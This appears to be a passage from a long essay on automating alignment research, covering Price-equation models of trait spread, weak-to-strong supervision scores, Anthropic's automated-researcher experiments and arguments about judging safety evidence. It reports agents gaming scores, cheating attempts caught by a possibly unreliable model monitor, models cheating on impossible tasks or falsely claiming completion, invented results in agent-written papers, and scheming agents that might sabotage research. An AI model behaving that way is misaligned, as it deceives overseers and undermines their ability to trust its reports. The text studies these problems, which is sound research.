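Grader-following increased in the o3 experiments, but the results did not explain why. In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues proposed a way to find out in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The team came from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and included Alexander Meinke, who had also worked on the o3 study. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, mathematically describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it against real training runs. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the discussion.

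*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how mathematics can help here. It uses an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in the average of a trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

where z says whether an answer has the trait, w says how much more common training makes that answer, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to go together. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that it sounds confident in 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It therefore sounds confident 60% of the time. Now let training reward only correctness, so that correct answers become one and a half times as common (w = 1.5) and wrong ones half as common (w = 0.5). The covariance is 0.1 and the average of w is 1, so confidence rises to 70% although nobody rewarded it.

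In a toy model built on the same principle, an unrewarded trait became more common when it correlated positively with answer quality and less common when it correlated negatively, and the equation closely matched both curves. The trait couldn't spread if no answer had it to begin with.

Another toy model, in *Physics of RL*, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit that suits one kind of task earns rewards only there, whereas working out what the grader will reward helps on every kind. With enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it starts out very rare. Developers add variety to stop models from learning shortcuts, such as heading for the end of the level because the coin was always there, so the same measure might fix one kind of misalignment and encourage a worse one.

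Price's equation had been available for 56 years, but alignment researchers had no reason to use it until they saw traits spread in models that were expensive to train. This kind of theory still has to predict something about large models that people wouldn't otherwise have guessed. If it does, it will be a good example of experiments supplying a concept.

### Does success on today's models mean anything for superhuman ones?

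Leike himself says that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can understand what current models produce. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is just as positive about current models. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after ideal reflection, he would find it a close call and probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future models.

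The objection holds for any result that depends on people recognising bad behaviour, but it is too strong as a general rule. Human-feedback training started with simulated robots and later worked on language models far more capable than anything its inventors had tested. Alignment techniques can therefore keep working when models become much more capable, at least while people can still judge the output. Some experiments also measure a trend rather than a level. If grader-following rises with more training in several models, that is evidence about the next model, even if none of those tested was superhuman.

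Researchers can also imitate the situation they are worried about, as Aschenbrenner recommended. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, label the training data for GPT-4. The weak model stands in for people and GPT-4 for a system that knows more than they do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

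If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong one scores 75% with weak labels but could have scored 80% with correct ones, the PGR is 75%, because the strong model gained 15 of a possible 20 points. Burns and colleagues recovered a large part of the gap on standard language tasks, but only a small part when GPT-4 had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. That is unfortunate, because reward models have to predict those preferences. A small model's mistakes also may not resemble the mistakes people would make about a superintelligence.

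Leike argues that researchers only need to build an AI system they can trust that is about as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align superintelligence directly. He thinks they will still be able to check its work because it is in their own field. He expects today's models to become such a system through many small improvements, with safeguards improving alongside. This would let developers stay on easy mode for longer, provided that alignment researchers can easily check alignment research.

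One result in Leike's essay fits the missing-ideas view better than it fits his own. His team spent a good part of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard tasks that have no clear criteria for success, and made little progress. They don't really know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, which would leave their techniques with nothing to improve. Anthropic had money, chips and capable people to put into the problem, so this is roughly what a shortage of ideas would look like inside a laboratory. But part of a year is a short time to judge by, since learning from human feedback took fourteen years.

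## Can AI systems produce alignment ideas in bulk?

A laboratory short of alignment ideas can now ask AI agents to propose some. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme tried this twice in 2026. Both times they gave teams of agents alignment problems with a numerical score, then left the agents to propose methods, run experiments and read one another's results. They call each agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR).

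### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which Collin Burns and colleagues studied in 2023 by training GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels. The measure was again the performance gap recovered (PGR), which runs from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on correct labels).

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Burns's team had recovered only a small part of the gap on this task. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap (a PGR of 0.23). Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

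The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers had less time, and they tuned known methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they gradually ended up tuning to the test data.

The methods' results on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers tested two of the methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on what the student could guess without training, and those guesses were poor for code.

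### How one of the methods works

One method, which scored 0.78 on the chat task, tries to work out which of the teacher's labels are wrong:

1. Before any training, the strong model says which of the two answers it prefers, under several differently worded prompts and with the answers in both orders. Its average leaning becomes a starting probability that answer A is better.
2. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and the steadiness of the strong model's leaning. It has no correct labels to check against, so it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's labels most probable.
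3. Bayes's rule combines the starting probability with the teacher's label to give a new label, expressed as a probability.
4. The strong model trains on the new labels.
5. The method uses the trained model's predictions to estimate the teacher's reliability again, then recalculates the labels. It goes through steps 4 and 5 twice.

Suppose the strong model initially gives A a 30% chance of being better, and the teacher picks A. If the teacher is right 80% of the time on such examples, the new probability is

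0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

and A remains the favourite. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the result is 0.39, and the label switches to B.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They say the model's initial leanings on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. When the model starts at a probability of 50%, the formula returns the teacher's reliability, 80% or 60%, so the method always keeps the teacher's choice. They suspect that they asked for the leanings badly, by having the model choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal.

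The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasised that the gains disappeared in production. That is accurate, but the method that failed had scored 0.78. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, while the technical account describes it only as one of the best. Neither reports a production test of the method that scored 0.97. The failure is still a warning, because Wen and colleagues found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

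### Ten measured failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from one problem to ten in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title later became *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which is a narrower claim. The failures included deception, power seeking, revealing private information and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model that showed it.

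Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The rules forbade them to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use any benchmark data, and a monitoring agent read their code before it ran.

For each benchmark, the score was

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

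The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%, lower than their ordinary average of 57%. A method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on any one benchmark, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on an easy one. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

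The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The researchers hid one additional benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods they selected for further testing also did better in almost all audits with Petri, an automated auditing tool of the kind Leike relied on. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

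Using several benchmarks was important. When the researchers gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model is processing), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other. The check for damage was fairly lenient. It would usually miss a drop in instruction-following scores of less than about 11 points, and those scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

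A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 August attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from those 39 attempts. In April, agents had gamed the score in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The August rate could be an underestimate because the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal what they are doing.

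### The contest with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and published on one of the failures. Contributors had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest was unfair to the researchers, who submitted a written plan and never saw how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero. Scores were combined with a geometric mean, so failing to improve on a single benchmark reduced the whole score to zero. A researcher who had seen that result might well have fixed the problem.

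The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. The tests on hidden benchmarks and in Petri show that the agents' methods worked, but the agents still had this advantage in the contest.

Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference look even larger. It compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of the six. Chen and colleagues don't claim a direct comparison, and they see the result as a reason to let agents find promising methods for people to refine. A fairer test would give researchers the same feedback and number of attempts as the agents.

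### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Most of these experiments used a strong model to fix much weaker ones. Developers who want AI to align its successors need weaker models to fix stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. Sonnet could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72% of the gap.

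Getting that close with so few resources is impressive, but the early version had already had some training on alignment data. Sonnet was also optimising directly for the Petri score, so the 65% does not come from an independent test. The full training also has to deal with much more than ten known failures. The run is good evidence that an AI system can use few resources to find fixes for problems that people can already measure, even in a somewhat stronger model.

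### Can volume make up for taste?

Researchers with good taste can sense which ideas will work before testing them. After the April study, Anthropic suggested that "the sheer volume of ideas" might compensate for a lack of taste, since agents could find by brute force what an expert would have guessed. The bottleneck would then be evaluating ideas rather than producing them. Wen and colleagues go a little further, calling it debatable whether the field needs taste at all or just diversity.

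Suppose an expert's ideas work one time in ten and an agent's one time in a hundred. An agent that tests 150 independent ideas has a 78% chance of finding at least one that works, and the expert would need about 14 attempts to match it. If the agent's 150 attempts cost less than the expert's 14, the agent is the better choice. But if the 150 ideas are variants of three basic ones, and all variants of an idea succeed or fail together, the agent's chance is only about 3%.

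The August agents mostly produced variants. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In some extra runs on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), the researchers sorted the methods into eight families and tracked their entropy, a measure of variety. Entropy would be 3 bits if all eight families were equally common. By the second half of the runs it was about 0.4 bits, roughly what you get if 92% of the methods belong to one family and the rest to another.

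The scores rose despite this concentration, and on two failures the agents switched to another family of methods when it worked better. So volume helped, but much of what it produced was refinement of ideas already in the literature.

The April study gives more support to diversity. When researchers gave each of nine agents a different starting direction, the team reached a score of 0.97. Nine agents that chose their own directions soon settled on a few approaches and stopped improving a little below 0.7. The assigned directions were deliberately vague, such as using tools for looking inside the model or changing the weight given to different examples. The researchers ran only one team of each kind, but if the difference is real, a few hints from people raised the score by about as much as the whole human baseline.

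Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments. The agents made much less progress with these than with vague directions. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work. The agents seem to have needed early results to decide which ideas to drop.

In August, human guidance made no difference. The researchers started 30 runs from one human idea each and let the agents choose for themselves in another 30, and the two groups ended with similar scores. They then gave teams of five agents five different human ideas for stopping jailbreaks. These teams began with more variety than teams that shared one idea, but lost that advantage within about 20 methods. Teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

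This result is evidence against the value of human taste, but only from a narrow test. All the agents had read a survey of methods that people had invented, and a human proposal drawn from the same literature might add little to that. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea had the same basic mechanism: training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The survey may also have affected the agents' scores. When the researchers removed it from a sycophancy run without internet access, the score fell from 29% to 21%, but they ran each version only once, and repeated runs can differ by more than that.

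The April and August results may be consistent. In April the best published method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so a push towards less obvious approaches had a lot of room to improve results. The August failures came in an area where many published methods already worked fairly well. If this explains the difference, human direction helps most where the known methods are poor, and people who think alignment lacks ideas describe the whole field that way.

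More volume also brought diminishing returns. Across the ten main runs, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. In a separate week-long experiment, 12 agents worked on ten failures together in a model with 72 billion parameters. The agents submitted the winning method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. Several had higher raw scores, but the researchers rejected each of them at least partly because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

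Petri audits of a few methods support the same conclusion. For deception, a mid-ranked method did as well as the top-ranked one, and for prompt injection it did almost as well. The benchmarks may have stopped being a useful guide to improvement, or the small models may have been close to their limit. In either case, the gains from later attempts were mostly limited to the benchmarks.

### New concepts or new combinations?

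The agents' methods are mostly built from known parts. An April method that reached a PGR of 0.93 starts with a 2022 technique from Burns and colleagues, which searches inside a model for a direction that tracks truth, and adds an evolutionary algorithm. Wen and colleagues describe another method as "alien". It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data, judging fit partly by whether similar examples have the same label. Statisticians have been discarding examples whose labels differ from their neighbours' since the 1970s, so the unusual part is the combination.

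*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tried to measure novelty by having AI judges search the literature and rate each method from 1 to 100. By this measure, the experienced researchers' ideas were no more original than the agents' winning methods. The agents' methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, against 36 and 41 for the human ideas. A score around 40 places a method between a close variant of a known technique and one that is recognisably related but adds something substantial.

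In two further runs, the researchers let the agents train only on methods that a judge found surprising. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and they did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the ordinary one, but the new sycophancy method was worse. The agents' usual conservatism may therefore come partly from the rules of the search, which reward a small, reliable gain over a strange idea that will probably fail.

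Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found even less novelty outside alignment. They ran seven models on 36 long research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Of the 252 best solutions, one for each model on each task, AI judges rated only three as new approaches. The tasks rewarded speed or accuracy rather than originality, but the result still suggests that new methods will be rare unless people ask for them.

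Combining existing ideas in a new way can be very valuable. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences mostly did this, and it changed the field. If the missing idea is a combination of known parts that would score better than the alternatives, AI agents have a decent chance of finding it.

The harder problems don't come with such a score. Calculating a PGR requires the correct labels, and nobody has them in the case of the swapped diamond. Wen and colleagues suggest that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could make progress on these problems by using it to train AI systems to judge research that people can't easily grade. But the method would have to work reliably where nobody can check it, and the PGR of the best method so far fell from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on code.

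### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no score to optimize. They gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the two results as if for a conference and rejected both.

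The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions similar to those the human authors had taken. They tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. Both papers scored highest, or joint highest, on originality, so a lack of ideas was not their main problem.

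The evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults, but stronger models have come out since. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found related problems in 117 papers written by agents. Some looked competitive to reviewers who saw only the manuscript. On inspection, the most common weaknesses were invented results, experiments too small to show much, and experiments that left out part of the plan.

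Running more agents does little to fix this kind of failure. A hundred agents that each abandon a promising question after ten hours produce a hundred weak papers, and without a score to rank them, somebody has to read them. Taste here includes knowing what evidence would settle a question and when to start again, as well as guessing which method will succeed.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects agents to take over running alignment experiments well before they can do the conceptual work, which for him includes deciding what to measure. Both Anthropic studies fit that order, since people chose the problems and the metrics. If an agent came up with a new way to measure honesty and other researchers adopted it, that would be much stronger evidence against the missing-ideas view than another high PGR.

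## Can anyone tell which alignment ideas are good?

If AI agents make ideas plentiful, the ability to tell good ideas from bad becomes scarce. Suppose a laboratory's agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and its reviewers approve 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones, so about 8% of the approved ideas are good. With ten times as many ideas of the same quality, they would approve 90 good ones and 990 bad ones, which is still about 8%. If the reviewers learned to reject 99% of the bad ideas, nearly half of the approved ideas would be good.

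Anthropic's two experiments with automated researchers relied mostly on a numerical score, rather than on reviewers, to judge ideas. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes its scores as only proxies for how a model will behave in use. Nobody tested whether the gains persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

People don't reliably agree about ideas from other people, either. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the field, had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky considered both of them honest, and doubted that people would do better with AI systems that might be lying. Experimental results can be just as open to dispute. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many misalignment studies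 that interpret models in human terms need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and Buhl of UK AISI and their colleagues (2026) examine what could go wrong if each generation of AI agents helped to align the next. In the plan they consider, people first confirm that the current agents are not scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Those agents then do alignment research on a slightly more capable generation. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers put the new agents to work, partly on assessing their successors.

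Bowkis and colleagues worry that the plan could fail because agents that aren't scheming still produce a convincing but wrong assessment. They set aside the possibilities that scheming agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a method that works. A laboratory that believes a wrong assessment goes ahead, whereas it would at least know it had failed if it hadn't found a method.

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction from Jan Leike between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though people may still judge it well. Most people can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though few can say exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and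 Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research is full of them.

They illustrate flawed judgement with the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Their mistake was understandable, since every other wave they knew of needed a medium. But the example shows that a whole field can share a mistake, and it illustrates how science usually recovers, by testing ideas until the bad ones fail. Recovery is slower in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test with confidence.

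The first of the two fuzzy tasks that matter most to Bowkis and colleagues is judging how much researchers can learn from a proxy about the system they care about. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark and try again, but they can't test whether a model is safe by putting it where it could do serious harm. They study proxies instead, such as honesty tests or weaker models.

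Work that looks clear-cut also involves such judgements. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the model's response. Agents may later invent their own metrics, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that optimised for it.

### Ten tests with the same blind spot

The second task is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they are very reassuring together. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

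A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose ten tests look for a flaw in a model, and each misses it 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose that all the tests rely on one assumption, which has a 25% chance of being false. If it is false, every test misses the flaw. If it is true, each test independently misses one time in 15. A single test still misses 30% of the time:

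0.25 + 0.75 × 1/15 = 0.30

But the chance that all ten miss the flaw is now 25%. To see what a safety assessment should conclude, suppose also that the model had a 50% chance of having the flaw before testing, and that a model without the flaw always passes.

| Tests the model has passed | Chance it is flawed, if the tests are independent | Chance it is flawed, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
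| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20% |

Someone who used the middle column when the right-hand one was true would be far too confident, even though every test had the error rate its designers reported. In the right-hand column, the last nine tests together barely reduce the chance of a flaw. Passing an eleventh test with the same 30% miss rate, but no connection to the shared assumption, would lower that chance from 20% to 7%.

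To vary the tests, people have to know which assumptions the tests share. It is easy to see when two papers use the same technique, but papers may also be linked because the agents that wrote them had the same training, or because their human reviewers have the same biases. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail together.

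An agent could pick out a few key papers to give people less to combine, but then they would have to trust its choice. Safety engineers already use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These should help with known connections but would leave out any that people haven't thought of.

### Why machine errors may be harder to spot

Human research has all these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to be worse in research done by machines. The most important is probably optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss.

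Suppose an agent's early work contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch half of the total. Now suppose training removes the kinds of error that reviewers caught, leaving 10 obvious and 90 subtle ones. The agent makes half as many errors, but the same reviewers now catch only 18% of them, so their approval is much weaker evidence that a paper is free of errors.

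Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, though not through millions of rounds of training. AI agents may also make stranger mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents also write faster than people can read, and hurried reviewers miss more. Eventually, an alignment method for superintelligence might rest on arguments that no human can follow.

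Bowkis and colleagues base this on how training works, not on a count of hidden errors in human and machine papers. They cite some bad behaviour on tasks that can't be done honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. Both models date from the spring of 2026, and people can catch most such errors fairly easily. The human experts who rejected the two agent-written machine-learning papers also found their faults easily. Bowkis and colleagues predict that errors will become harder to find as agents improve, and one of their proposed experiments would help check this. One team would have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with an agent's help.

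### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

In most fields, a mistake that reviewers miss shows up later, when someone tries to use the result. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) argues that alignment may lack this safeguard. The note, written for colleagues at UK AISI, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill someone, while testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may not show how it works in people.

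Developers trying to make AI more capable face a mild form of this trade-off. To train an AI to make money, they could reward it for the value of a pretend trading account, then of a real one, and finally of a whole company. Each measure is more direct than the last and carries more financial and legal risk. Even when using a whole company, an irresponsible developer could probably fail several times and learn from it. Nobody can score an idea for capabilities research on sight either, but a good one eventually improves a benchmark.

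The direct way to test an alignment method for superintelligence is to build a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. The safe tests are indirect. One of the easiest is to ask people whether the research looks good, but this creates the optimisation pressure that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Griffin thinks automated alignment can keep up with automated capabilities research only if someone finds alignment tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

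This difficulty depends partly on how different superintelligence is from what comes before it. A reader of Griffin's note was encouraged that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with ever smaller gaps between model releases. Carlsmith adds that people can predict the result of the most dangerous test without running it. Before he hands his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, he can be quite confident that Bob won't stab him. The example is a fair reason to think evidence can extend to untested cases, but it is less reassuring about a system that can tell when people are testing it, which Carlsmith accepts is a crucial problem.

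### Automating the empirical part first

Carlsmith agrees that people are bad at judging some alignment research, so he would begin with the parts they judge well. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, people only need to check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well run and what else the proposed explanation predicts, and experts have come to agree about a great deal. Their record of judging conceptual research is much weaker, because there they can only think and argue. He counts a lot of current alignment research as normal science, with some advantages over biology because researchers can inspect or change any part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

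Carlsmith's plan is to automate this empirical research and then do a huge amount of it to find better ways of judging the conceptual kind. Among the experiments he suggests are these:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and find out which techniques help people who had missed them.
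- Run a simulated civilisation and compare its history with AI forecasts of what would happen.
- Train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it at difficulty 2, as evidence of how it will do at difficulty 3, where nobody can check.

In the last experiment, people judge the process behind a piece of work instead of the work itself. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by following the equations, or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Similarly, people might trust an AI's conceptual work because they have studied how its good behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or because they have examined its internal workings and found no sign of deception.

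Carlsmith also expects commercial incentives to help. A company that wants AI to design products or cure cancer also needs to judge work whose quality is hard to measure, and will pay for better ways to do it. But he notes that this help might come too late, and that mistakes in alignment could do far more harm than mistakes in commercial work.

The hard part of the plan is getting from difficulty 2 to difficulty 3. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of developers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The developers can't easily mark such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent only becomes good at predicting the results of unreliable tests. To know whether its skill carries over to designing experiments, developers need either a theory of generalisation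 or a way to mark the designs.

Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones could make alignment ideas easier to evaluate. Debate does this by turning a claim into a chain of deductive steps, so that a judge only has to examine the disputed step. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and current methods have no good way to combine correlated probabilities. Some of the smaller judgements will also remain fuzzy. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant one experiment is to the final estimate.

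The two positions are closer than they look. Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that Carlsmith would presumably welcome, such as giving non-experts a task that experts can mark. Carlsmith says that combining varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual work. They disagree mainly about how much these experiments can show. Carlsmith needs them to work only for AI about as good as the best human researchers, which is easier to judge than a superintelligence.

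Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper who has since helped found Resolution, expects a change at around that level, which he calls a "phase shift" in the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. Below it, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes, but above it, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. He thinks the AI companies' plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes may leave little margin for error if the methods suddenly fail. A long run of good results below the shift would therefore be weaker evidence than it seemed that the methods will work above it.

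### Does ordinary science already depend on conceptual steps?

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science is less empirical than the essay suggests. The reader had wanted to know how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. As far as the reader could tell, the lower figure was the time the chemical took to leave the gap between two neurons, and the sources that gave it assumed the chemical left by being reabsorbed. The reader thought most of it drifts away instead.

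The reader then imagined a scientist who trusts only tests. She would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and probably decide that biology is messy. To find the mistake, she would have to ask whether one of the experiments measured what its authors thought it did. The reader suspected that some well-known alignment experiments contain the same kind of mistake, but could not say which ones.

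Carlsmith replied that such thinking doesn't make research conceptual in his sense, because once someone suggests that the chemical drifts away, biologists can probably test the suggestion. People could therefore still evaluate the work of an AI trained to make such suggestions.

The reader was not satisfied. If an AI names something missing from a paper, people can usually check whether it is right, but if it says the paper looks good, they can't check that nothing is missing. This seems to me the most important point in the exchange, because a safety assessment is largely a claim that nothing important is missing. Another participant suggested requiring only that the AI be not much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. People could measure that by giving both the same old papers with known flaws, but they would learn little about flaws that everyone misses.

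Carlsmith answered that companies face the same problem when they ask an AI for a better neural network design, so they have a strong incentive to solve it. The critic roughly agreed, but added that if today's methods don't make AI good at conceptual thinking, whatever replaces them may disrupt other parts of the plan. So they agreed that ordinary science needs conceptual thinking and that the market will pay for it. This doesn't resolve the problem for the work that most resembles philosophy, where Carlsmith himself expects people to have the most trouble.

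A third reader explained why that trouble tends to last. In sciences such as geology, a few people with good judgement often work out the answer from hints, then gather evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Supporters of plate tectonics could always go to the middle of the Atlantic and collect more. Philosophers can't settle arguments this way, so bad ideas survive, and their supporters can rise through the profession and hire like-minded people. If this is right, a few people may already be able to tell which alignment ideas are good, but everyone else has no reliable way to identify those people.

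### Institutions as the barrier

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML conference, argues that progress in alignment depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes an assumption behind many plans for automated alignment. In what it calls the "big" version of this assumption, the capability of AI systems limits alignment research. Better AI would then speed up the research and raise the danger at the same time, and some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6–12 months.

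If so, a laboratory can't count on catching up at the last moment. It might have thousands of capable agents but nobody with the time to check their work or the authority to delay a launch because of it. Hiring and training people for these roles could easily take more than a year. Carlsmith has similar worries about resources, since alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback.

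*Automation collapse* explains why people still have to do some of this work. If they trust the agents' research only because they test its outputs, they need a written argument that the whole setup is safe. The argument has to cover the agent in charge, its environment and the final evaluation, and show that the evaluation would catch any unsafe system the research produced.

Institutions can solve some of the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe. More reviewers would help with the volume of work, and requiring models from several companies to check each result would reduce the errors that come from shared training. One reader of Griffin's note imagined asking a famous mathematician to check the mathematics and compiler engineers to check the design, but wouldn't risk the world on their answers. Each expert could be right about their own part and still not know whether the parts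 add up to a safe system. A well-staffed institution would have the same problem until someone worked out how to check the whole system.

### Is judging ideas itself a conceptual problem?

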